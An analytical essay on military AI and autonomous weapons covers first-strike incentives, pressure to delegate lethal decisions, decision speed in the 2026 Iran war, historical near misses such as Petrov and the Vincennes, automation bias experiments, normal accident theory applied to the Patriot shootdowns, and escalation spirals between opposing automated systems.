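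Haas described how a swarm could create an incentive to strike first if it were easy to destroy in its hangars but very hard to find once operating. In a crisis, the rival would have a reason to attack early and the owner would have a reason to launch early, and a launch by either could prompt the other to follow. Yet he concluded that autonomous weapons do not necessarily favour whoever moves first. This incentive depends on where a country keeps them and how it controls them. For example, a few exposed programming centres would make tempting targets, but designers can avoid that weakness.

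Large numbers of cheap weapons could even make a first strike less attractive. Schelling noted that concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual case for limiting missile numbers. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. If the country has 200 missiles, an attacker must fire about 200 to bring it down to 100. If it has 400, the attacker must fire two at each, or 800 in all, and if it has 800, three at each, or 2,400. As the country adds missiles, the number an attacker needs grows much faster than the number of targets.

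The same logic applies to 800 drones scattered along a coast, but not to 800 drones packed into four ships, because an attacker could destroy them all by sinking the ships. Cold War missiles with several warheads created a similar problem, since each missile could threaten several enemy missiles and was also a valuable target. Cheap drones therefore reduce the gain from striking first only if their owner also disperses the vehicles that carry them, the crews that prepare them and the links that direct them. This dispersal may be hard to achieve because small drones often need a larger vehicle to bring them within range.

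Threats to nuclear forces raise the stakes because they could make a government fear for its survival. Davis (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, warned that AI able to find mobile missiles could upset deterrence if a disarming strike merely seemed possible. He also thought that better intelligence could help stability by improving decisions. Horowitz doubted that finding the missiles would be enough. An attacker would need to track launchers across a country and strike them together before they moved. Tracking submarines would require a huge number of quiet, long-lasting sensors. These are strong reasons to doubt that a disarming attack would succeed, but they do less to reassure a government that wrongly believes it would.

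### Why a reluctant government might delegate

In March 2016, while still in office, Robert Work said that the United States would not let machines decide to kill. He allowed exceptions for tasks that require faster-than-human reactions, such as cyber and electronic warfare. But he added, as Altmann and Sauer reported, that the United States might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how best to compete.

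The preference Work described depends on what the rival does. A government may want human approval on both sides because it fears accidents. But if the rival delegates the decision to machines, waiting for approval could mean losing every engagement. As in the choice between waiting and striking, the government has to weigh two risks: causing an accident by delegating needlessly, and losing because it is the only slow side. A government that thinks its rival is likely enough to delegate will do the same, even if both would have preferred to keep people in charge.

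Credible reassurance could therefore keep both governments from delegating, unless one of them wanted to delegate regardless of what the other did. Enthusiasts for hyperwar come close to recommending unconditional delegation. Much of the dispute about an arms race in delegation depends on whether governments would delegate regardless or only because they feared that their rivals would, and governments have good reasons to hide their preference.

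A government's assurance that humans control its weapons is also difficult to verify. Altmann and Sauer pointed out that the difference between a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one might be a single checkbox in its software. The two could look identical from outside, so counting a rival's boats would not reveal which decisions it had delegated to them. A government could change the setting within minutes of an inspection, and a navy might require human approval for years, then abandon it within hours during a crisis.

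Recent evidence shows more clearly that countries are racing to acquire drones than that they are racing to hand decisions over to machines. In July 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the American armed forces to buy small drones faster and treat the cheapest ones as expendable. That order concerned numbers and procurement, and a larger fleet can still operate under human approval. Horowitz found some evidence of restraint in nuclear matters. The United States, Britain, France and China have said they will keep AI out of key decisions on using nuclear weapons, and sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on responsible military AI. He made an exception for Russia, which has announced a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon, though experts disagree about how close it is to deployment.

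Horowitz thought the evidence too thin for even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability. He mainly predicts that governments confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack will be less likely to take dangerous risks with AI than governments that lack that confidence. He also expects people to overrate new technology in its early years, which could lead a government to delegate decisions to machines before they are reliable enough. His prediction about nuclear forces is less reassuring when applied to patrol boats, because losing one doesn't threaten a country's survival. A government that would never let software launch a nuclear missile might readily let it return fire at sea.

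## Decision time and the value of human hesitation

The usual reason for letting a patrol boat return fire on its own is that nobody has time to ask permission. Whether that is true depends on how fast the system decides, how fast the weapon travels and how fast the government deliberates. Speeding up one of these steps helps only if it was causing the delay.

### Three clocks

A warship under missile attack has very little time to respond. A radar 20 metres above the water can't detect a missile skimming at five metres until it is about 28 kilometres away, because the curve of the earth hides it. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers that distance in about 90 seconds, and one flying three times as fast takes about 30. The American Phalanx, a gun that fires at missiles in roughly the last mile, has about five seconds against the slower missile and less than two against the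 faster one. An officer who needed ten seconds to recognise the threat would be too late, so navies let such guns fire automatically. The government deliberates beforehand, when it decides who may switch on the automatic mode.

A cyberattack has almost no travel time. In January 2003 the number of computers infected by the Slammer worm at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached most vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. But an attacker may spend months finding a way in, and a victim may need weeks to work out who did it. After hackers crippled Sony Pictures in November 2014, the FBI took nearly four weeks to blame North Korea publicly. That kind of delay slows a government's retaliation, but it would not slow the automatic counterattack that Velez-Green imagined, which would hit whatever computer the intrusion seemed to come from.

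In an air strike, the flight is often the slow part. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the US Air Force's special operations command, credited AI with cutting the time needed to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. But a Tomahawk cruise missile flies at about 880 kilometres an hour and takes about 48 minutes to reach a target 700 kilometres away. Suppose staff once took two hours to prepare such a strike and software cuts this to ten seconds. The whole attack is then only about three and a half times as fast, even though preparation is 720 times as fast.

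Governments take longer to decide when they can. President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962 and announced a naval blockade six days later. On the first day, he and several advisers had leaned towards an air strike. A nuclear attack would leave no time for such second thoughts, since an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president might have six minutes to decide how to respond.

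After a clash between armed boats, ministers might need a day to agree on what happened. That delay is dangerous mainly if the shooting continues or spreads in the meantime. If it stops, how long they can take depends on public anger and the rival government.

### Does the faster side win?

The belief that speed wins owes much to John Boyd's thinking about air combat over Korea. The Soviet-built MiG-15 could climb faster than the American F-86 and, at high altitude, turn more tightly. But the F-86's canopy gave its pilot a better view, and its powered controls let him switch manoeuvres quickly. Boyd reasoned that each switch left the MiG's pilot responding to a manoeuvre that was already over. He later applied the idea to armies, citing Germany's six-week defeat of France in 1940 as one example.

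The evidence from Korea is weaker than it once looked. The US Air Force claimed about ten MiGs for every F-86 it lost, but later research lowered that ratio considerably, and many of the American pilots were more experienced than their opponents. Boyd also did not think speed was enough. He gave most weight to orientation, the step in which a pilot or commander makes sense of what he has seen. If a commander misunderstands the situation, going through the cycle faster only leads him to the wrong action sooner.

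Advocates of military AI often leave out that condition. The Pentagon argued in its January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’* by the Singapore broadcaster CNA. Days later Pete Hegseth praised Elon Musk's advice to "accelerate like hell", according to the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*.

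Fast targeting also does little for an army that is short of ammunition. In 2022 press reports credited a Ukrainian artillery program, GIS Arta, with cutting the time between spotting a target and firing from about 20 minutes to one or two. In early 2024, while Congress held up American aid, Russian guns were firing at least five shells for every Ukrainian one, and quick targeting could not make up the difference. By the war's fourth anniversary in February 2026, both armies could find and hit a vehicle near the front within minutes, which made it hard for either to gather troops and advance. Speed helped Ukraine hold off a larger army but did not decide the war.

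Boyd's reasoning works best where a few early blows can decide the outcome, as in a dogfight. It is weaker against an enemy who can survive those blows, replace the losses and wait.

### The 2026 war on Iran

The United States and Israel had a large advantage in speed in the attack on Iran that they began on 28 February 2026. American planners used the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, which combines satellite images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed weapons and lines of attack.

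Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, said that AI tools could turn work that used to take "hours and sometimes even days into seconds", and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. DefenseScoop noted that he did not name the tools. People familiar with a later Pentagon review gave a more modest figure, saying that Maven had helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Lowy Institute's essay put the gain at tenfold.

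These figures describe different tasks, and the ones about the war come mostly from officials or unnamed insiders. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). The best outside evidence predates the war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Georgetown University research on an American army corps that used Maven. Twenty people in the corps performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 had in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

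American forces reported striking more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, so the pace fell by roughly two-thirds after the first day, although there is no reason to think the software slowed down. Much of the first day's speed came from preparation. Maven had generated hundreds of possible targets while planners were still getting ready for a potential strike, according to Washington Post sources cited in News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026).

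That day, a quick decision based on bad information sent two Tomahawk missiles into a primary school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible for the strike and that it was a war crime, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026).

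AI's role is less certain, because the evidence comes mainly from a Bloomberg report in which unnamed officials described an unpublished Pentagon investigation. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system with no link to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relayed that the order for an overwhelming opening assault then left less time to finalise targets, and that some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The published accounts describe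 people who could have stopped the strike but lacked the time or information to see why they should, and do not establish that an AI chose the school.

Cooper said that the United States had achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days, but by July he had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and few oil tankers were using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

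Speed probably helped the attackers kill Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day and hit many sites before Iran could move what was in them. It did not make his successor give in. Nobody can rerun the campaign without AI to see how much difference it made, and American air power would have done great damage either way. Still, a side with a large lead in targeting speed did not end the war quickly, which counts against the prediction that hyperwar would be decisive.

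### Petrov, B-59 and the Vincennes

If speed gives less of an advantage than its advocates expect, slowing down to avoid a mistake may also sacrifice less than they expect. Stanislav Petrov's judgement in September 1983 is the best-known example of delay as a safeguard. He did not fully trust the new Soviet satellite system, and he thought a real American first strike would involve far more than the five missiles it had reported. He reported a malfunction before ground radars could have confirmed or ruled out an attack, and later described his decision as at best a 50-50 guess.

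Whether Petrov prevented a war is disputed. His job was to report an attack, and the General Staff and the Soviet leader would still have had to decide what to do. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a launch required confirmation from several systems. Russia had an interest in saying so, but some specialists also doubt that Moscow would have fired on satellite data alone. Still, a report from Petrov that the missiles were real would have come at a dangerous time, because Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

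The evidence about the submarine B-59 is less clear. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small practice charges to make it surface. Washington had sent Moscow a description of these signals, but the submarine's officers apparently never received it. The batteries were low, the heat was extreme and the crew had lost contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, an officer aboard, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his men to ready a torpedo with a nuclear warhead. In Orlov's account, Savitsky calmed down after talking with Vasily Arkhipov, a senior staff officer who happened to be aboard.

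Other Soviet submariners doubted that Savitsky gave such an order. The popular version, in which three officers had to agree and Arkhipov alone refused, is also uncertain. Arkhipov described a different moment of danger, after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead, firing and shining searchlights. In the historian Serhii Plokhy's reconstruction, Savitsky took this for an attack and ordered a dive, but a signalman got stuck in the hatch with his lamp. Arkhipov, still on the bridge, saw that the Americans were signalling and stopped the preparations. If that is right, the delay was accidental, and it helped because somebody could still see the American ships.

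The crew of the USS Vincennes made a fatal error under time pressure. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire less than four minutes after he learned of the possible threat. The missiles destroyed Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard.

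According to the US Navy's inquiry, the ship's Aegis combat system recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but the crew had to interpret those data, and under stress they reported something else. This is a narrower claim than that of Kahn and colleagues, who write that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected its output. The captain of USS Sides, a nearby frigate that was not in the gunboat battle, followed the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

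Rogers also knew that hesitation could be deadly. In May 1987, the crew of the American frigate USS Stark had failed to defend the ship against an Iraqi jet, which hit it with two missiles and killed 37 sailors.

### What a pause needs

Waiting helps if new evidence can arrive in the meantime and if it comes from a separate source. Suppose a warning system gives one false alarm a year, while a real attack might come once a century. When the alarm sounds, the odds are about 100 to 1 that it is false. Now add a second sensor that works independently and is right 95 per cent of the time, whether or not there is an attack. Its reading changes the odds by a factor of 0.95 / 0.05, or 19:

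- If the second sensor detects nothing, the odds against a real attack rise to 1,900 to 1.
- If it detects an attack, the odds fall to 100 to 19, which still leaves only a 16 per cent chance that the attack is real.

A second screen fed by the same satellite would leave the odds at 100 to 1, however long the officer studied it. Independent evidence matters even more in a severe crisis. If officers initially think an alarm is as likely to be real as false, the second sensor moves the chance of a real attack to either 5 or 95 per cent, depending on whether it also detects an attack.

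Petrov had no second sensor when he made his report, but the small number of missiles gave him a separate reason for doubt. Rogers had to rely on a crew that had already misread the aircraft. At Minab, the crucial evidence existed years before the strike, so a few more minutes would have helped only if somebody had looked outside the main database.

The person who doubts also needs the authority to refuse, and must be able to use it without ruining their career. The Navy removed the Stark's captain from command. Rogers kept his command and later received a medal for his time in it. An officer who compared the two cases could reasonably conclude that failing to fire was worse for a career than firing by mistake. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for not keeping his log properly.

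Famous near misses are also a biased sample. People remember the officers whose doubts proved right, while those who waited and lost their ships seldom appear in arguments for human control. The cases are evidence that hesitation can prevent a disaster, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

### A person with seconds to approve

Armed forces often promise that a person will approve each attack. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence, could weaken that promise. Horowitz counts the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as an example of this bias.

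Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the problem with roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, which could be right or wrong, and could keep or change their first answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

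People changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, those with the least background in AI had about a 20 per cent chance of switching, compared with 25 per cent for those with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. People also switched more often when the task was harder or when the researchers said the adviser had been tested thoroughly.

However, switching isn't always a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than tossing a coin, so many had little reason to prefer their own answer.

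To study errors directly, the follow-up by Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were of similar age and had attended university. In easier rounds where the AI's advice contradicted the participant's first answer, the cadets followed bad advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9 per cent for the civilians. Both groups rejected good advice about 45 per cent of the time. The cadets had more background in AI and did better during practice, but their advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for both.

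On this evidence, stubbornness was more common than blind trust. But the cadets were not yet officers, and nobody was in danger. The experiment also left out errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a machine has not prompted them.

That gap matters for weapons because the effect of stubbornness depends on what happens if the person does nothing. A person in the loop who sticks with an initial "no" prevents a shot, whereas a person on the loop has to act to prevent one, so passivity lets the weapon fire. Reliable machines can make such passivity worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. A supervisor who has watched a system make a thousand correct decisions may be badly prepared to stop a wrong one.

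Even an alert person can do little to check a recommendation in ten seconds. They can look at the screen, but they can't phone another ship or find an old intelligence note. The picture on the screen usually comes from the same sensors and software that produced the recommendation, so the person's approval usually adds no independent evidence.

Kahn and colleagues think early reports were probably wrong to say that Israeli officers in Gaza had only seconds to approve targets suggested by an AI system called Lavender. They think human commanders decided how much error was acceptable in the rules they set. If so, a stricter rule would have fixed more than a longer look at each target.

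### Using speed to buy time

The same technology could give people longer to think. Horowitz argues that software able to recognise a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time to decide before the missile arrives. They could then rely less on snap judgement and might be less likely to answer a false warning with a pre-emptive strike. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and identification takes two minutes instead of ten, a president who would otherwise have six minutes to decide would have fourteen.

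This is a strong argument for faster sensors and analysis, and it doesn't require automatic firing. Its weakness is that commanders may use the minutes they save for something else. In Iran the time saved on targeting could have gone into checking each site more carefully, but the rush to open the war with a massive assault reportedly left less time for that.

Better detection also helps little when rival boats patrol close together, because it can give a supervisor only a few extra seconds. In that case, governments that want time to think have to create it before the encounter, by keeping the boats further apart or by not letting them fire at the first sign of attack.

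## Accidents in tightly coupled military systems

Distance between two patrol boats gives people slack, meaning time and room to notice a failure and stop it before it spreads. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will always have serious accidents. Lack of slack is half of his explanation, which is called normal accident theory.

### Complexity without slack

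Interactions are complex, in Perrow's sense, when parts of a system affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Coupling is tight when there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items", a definition that appears in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

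Tight coupling and complexity are each manageable alone. A dam is tightly coupled, but its engineers know how it can fail. A university is complex, but a problem in one department can last a term without harming another. A nuclear plant is both, so small faults can combine in a way nobody foresaw and do damage before anyone works out what is happening.

Testing cannot rule out harmful interactions between parts, because there are too many combinations to check. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Adding a safety device adds another part, which can fail or interact with the rest. Such systems are also hard to manage, because tight coupling favours central control and drilled responses, while complexity favours people on the spot who can improvise.

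On 28 March 1979, moisture from a leaking seal at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania got into an unrelated system and shut off pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid its warning light. A relief valve then stuck open without the operators knowing. All this took 13 seconds. In Scharre's retelling of Perrow's account, the operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

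"Normal" here means that such accidents follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare. This definition is also a weakness of the theory, because a disaster that happens once every ten thousand years is as inevitable in the long run as one that happens every ten years.

### Sagan's test

Other researchers studied organisations such as aircraft carriers, nuclear submarines and air traffic control, which ran dangerous technology with very few accidents. Their work became known as high reliability theory. They attributed the low accident rates to experienced operators, constant practice and a habit of studying small failures. They also credited letting authority pass to whoever knows most when something goes wrong, which is their answer to Perrow's management problem.

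Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, tested both theories on the US nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The arsenal had never caused an accidental nuclear war, which seemed to support high reliability theory, so Sagan searched the records for near misses.

On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, which he had taken for an intruder, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at Volk Field in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

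Another accident involved a safeguard. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that if contact with the radar was lost, the crew could report whether it had been attacked. In January 1968, a bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four nuclear weapons aboard. If it had hit the radar, commanders would have lost contact with both at once, much as they would in a real attack.

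Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained this record better than high reliability theory did. He also found that people hid mistakes to avoid blame, which limited how much their organisations learned. But the near misses he studied all ended safely, and a defender of high reliability theory could count that in its favour. The dispute is hard to settle because each side can explain away awkward cases. Normal accident theorists can argue that a safe system may not have had its accident yet, while high reliability theorists can argue that an organisation that has an accident may not have been highly reliable.

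### Two Patriot shootdowns

Both theories can be applied to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, in which software helped choose the target. A Patriot crew is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode.

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the computer's criteria for identifying these missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world. The inquiry thought the criteria should have covered only the missiles Iraq was known to have.

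Friend-or-foe identification should have caught the mistake. The battery sent the aircraft an encrypted query and got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler query that all coalition aircraft used, though these would not have helped if the whole transponder had lost power.

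The battery also lacked its own communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio. The missing equipment deprived them of a wider picture of the airspace and may have been why they lacked the codes. One late shipment may therefore have weakened two checks that looked independent.

That left the crew, who approved the launch. They had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence, or under ten seconds, according to Hawley (2007) in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The Army had trained them to fire early and trust the system, which encouraged automation bias. An Army briefing, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), said that 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles had eroded some of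 the skills Patriot officers needed to keep track of everything in the air. Had the crew waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Commanders then left batteries in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody had taken a second look. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who led a later review of the shootdowns, describes this safeguard in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

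On 2 April interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. In Hawley's account, the interceptor switched on its seeker, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, but Central Command decided no disciplinary action was warranted, as Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*.

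This second shootdown fits Perrow's theory more closely. The standby rule and the order were both sensible, but combined with automatic mode, they made a precaution work as a command to fire. The Tornado's loss owed more to known weaknesses. Tests had shown that the Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the Army neither fully fixed the problem nor taught crews about it.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. That stopped the accidents, but getting permission could easily have taken too long to stop a ballistic missile. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that the Patriots needed to stop.

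According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles did any damage. But two of the 11 American engagements were against friendly aircraft. The board noted that about 60 batteries had watched 41,000 coalition flights, which gave them millions of chances to make a mistake. With two million chances, an error rate of one in a million would produce two shootdowns.

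### When every machine makes the same mistake

The faulty classification criteria were part of the software, so another battery using them could have made the same mistake about the same aircraft. People vary more, and Scharre argues that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once, whereas thousands of identical weapons could.

Suppose a thousand crews each face a confusing radar picture, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly opening fire, independently of the others. Now replace the crews with a thousand machines that all run the same software and see the same picture. One radar picture in 1,000 triggers a flaw in that software.

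| | Independent crews | Identical machines |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average number of errors | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no error | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more errors | about 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all thousand err | practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

Although the average is the same, the machines are about 10,000 times as likely to produce ten or more wrongful attacks at once. A thousand mistaken shots would look like an offensive to the other side, even if a single one may look like an accident.

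The flaw is also harder to discover in the machines. One of the crews will probably make a mistake within the first few encounters, which warns commanders. The machines have about a 61 per cent chance of getting through 500 encounters without an error, and a navy could take such a record as proof that the machines were safe.

The example exaggerates the contrast. Crews who share the same training and doctrine are not fully independent, as the Patriot crews' habit of trusting the system shows. Machines in different places also encounter different conditions. If the thousand machines were split evenly among 20 straits, with independent conditions in each, all thousand would almost never fail together, but there would still be about a 2 per cent chance that all 50 machines in at least one strait would fail together.

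Separate backups can fail together if one event can reach them all. At Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, a tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators. A navy could reduce this danger by using software from different developers, or by installing each update on a few boats first. Both measures cost money and make a fleet harder to maintain. Identical software also has an advantage, because a single correction can fix every machine, whereas an army has to retrain its crews one by one.

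### Faults built in years earlier

According to Perrow, operators of the most dangerous systems can only live with the risk, shut the system down or redesign it radically. High reliability theory suggests training people better. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that both theories concentrate on what happens once a system is in service and neglect how armed forces buy and develop its software.

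He mainly criticizes "waterfall" development, in which officials settle the requirements at the start and contractors then design, build and test the software in sequence. Users try it near the end, when changes are expensive. They can be left with confusing displays, hidden hazards and known faults that nobody will pay to fix.

One of Ding's cases is the Vincennes, whose crew reported that a climbing airliner was descending. An engineer at RCA, which built the ship's Aegis combat system, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without it, the crew had to compare altitude readings taken at different times during a battle. The Navy's 153-page investigation refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

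Hawley learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American missile defence system of the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there would be little else to hit. The Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. A better-trained crew might have questioned the computer's classification of the Tornado, but could not have rewritten the classification criteria in a minute.

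The decisions that matter most for preventing accidents may therefore come years before a weapon goes on patrol. Governments would need to involve operators while engineers are still designing the system, test it in cluttered and confusing conditions, and set aside money to change it afterwards. Investigators would have to examine the contractor's decisions as well as the crew's.

Ding's evidence that this works comes from the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. The US Air Force planned the flights with software from Kessel Run, its in-house development team, which built its tools by repeatedly testing them with users. When the volume of flights overloaded the program, the team made several fixes within 12 hours. But that was one operation lasting 17 days, and the software scheduled aircraft rather than choosing targets. His other three main cases are all accidents, so they cannot show how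 often waterfall projects produce safe systems. Frequent updates can also cause failures, as happened at Knight Capital when an update missed one of its eight servers.

Fixing a known problem can also take a long time. In a test of upgraded Patriot software in 2006, Hawley's team found that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that led to them, were still far too common.

### One side's accident

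All these accidents happened within one country's forces or among allies, or killed people outside the fight. They are good evidence that an armed machine will sometimes fire at the wrong target, but weak evidence of how a rival would respond. After the Tornado was lost, American and British investigators shared evidence, and Britain had no reason to suspect a deliberate attack. When one American drone boat hit another in a 2025 test, there was no foreign government to respond.

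One incident in Iraq came slightly closer to an exchange of fire. According to Ding, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 two days after the Tornado's loss, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. The Defense Science Board reports that he believed it was an enemy system. Nobody was hurt. A machine's mistake had provoked an attack, but a person decided to fire, and the fight ended once it became clear that the pilot and the battery were on the same side.

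Perrow's theory of normal accidents was about systems whose operators all want to avoid disaster, so it only partly fits two rival fleets treated as a single tightly coupled system. Each fleet may want the other's weapons to fail, and may hide the information needed to understand why they did. The theory also doesn't explain how a government decides whether a mistaken attack is worth a war.

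## Reactions between opposing machines that cannot be tested in advance

Two machines can cause a disaster without either one malfunctioning. American drivers make way for an ambulance by pulling to the right, while Indian drivers pull to the left. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, tested what happens when AI drivers with these two habits share a road. They gave one copy of OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 extra training on the American rule and another on the Indian rule. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training.

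Each model followed the rule it had learned, so testing either one alone would have revealed no fault. The researchers deliberately chose rules that conflict, so the result shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are. The two drivers also had the same goal, unlike rival navies.

### When both sides return fire

A simple model shows how weapons could fail in the same way. Each side's software returns a fixed amount of force for each unit it receives, called its response ratio. Suppose side A's ratio is 1.2, because its designers want any attacker to suffer more than it inflicts, and side B's is 0.9, because its designers want to de-escalate. A's boat fires one unit by mistake. B returns 0.9, and A answers with 1.2 × 0.9, or 1.08. The force compounds like the two booksellers' prices, growing by 8 per cent each round. If B's ratio is 0.8 instead, each round multiplies the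 force by 0.96 and the exchange dies out.

| Rounds | Time at 2 seconds a round | Time at 2 hours a round | Force with ratios 1.2 and 0.9 | Force with ratios 1.2 and 0.8 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 9 | 18 seconds | 18 hours | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 1 minute | 2.5 days | 10 | 0.29 |
| 60 | 2 minutes | 5 days | 101 | 0.09 |

If an officer needed two minutes to make sense of the first report, the fire would already be a hundred times as heavy at the faster pace, while at the slower pace the first reply would not yet have come. Greater speed leaves people no time to notice the spiral, though it does not cause it.

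B's designers meant to show restraint, but they did not know that A's ratio was 1.2. To prevent escalation, they needed a ratio below about 0.83. Fire can escalate even when both designs are restrained. If both sides choose 0.95 but each side's sensors overestimate incoming fire by 10 per cent, each returns about 1.05 units for every unit it receives, and force grows by 9 per cent a round.

An exchange that dies out can still do a lot of damage. With ratios of 1.2 and 0.8, the mistaken first unit and all the fire that follows add up to 45 units.

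### What a fixed ratio leaves out

Real weapons run out of ammunition. If A's boat carries 100 units, it runs out after about 29 rounds of the growing exchange, or just under a minute at two seconds a round. By then, it is firing about nine times as much per round as it did at the start. Two boats therefore can't start a large war with what they carry, and the fighting can keep growing only if it draws in other units.

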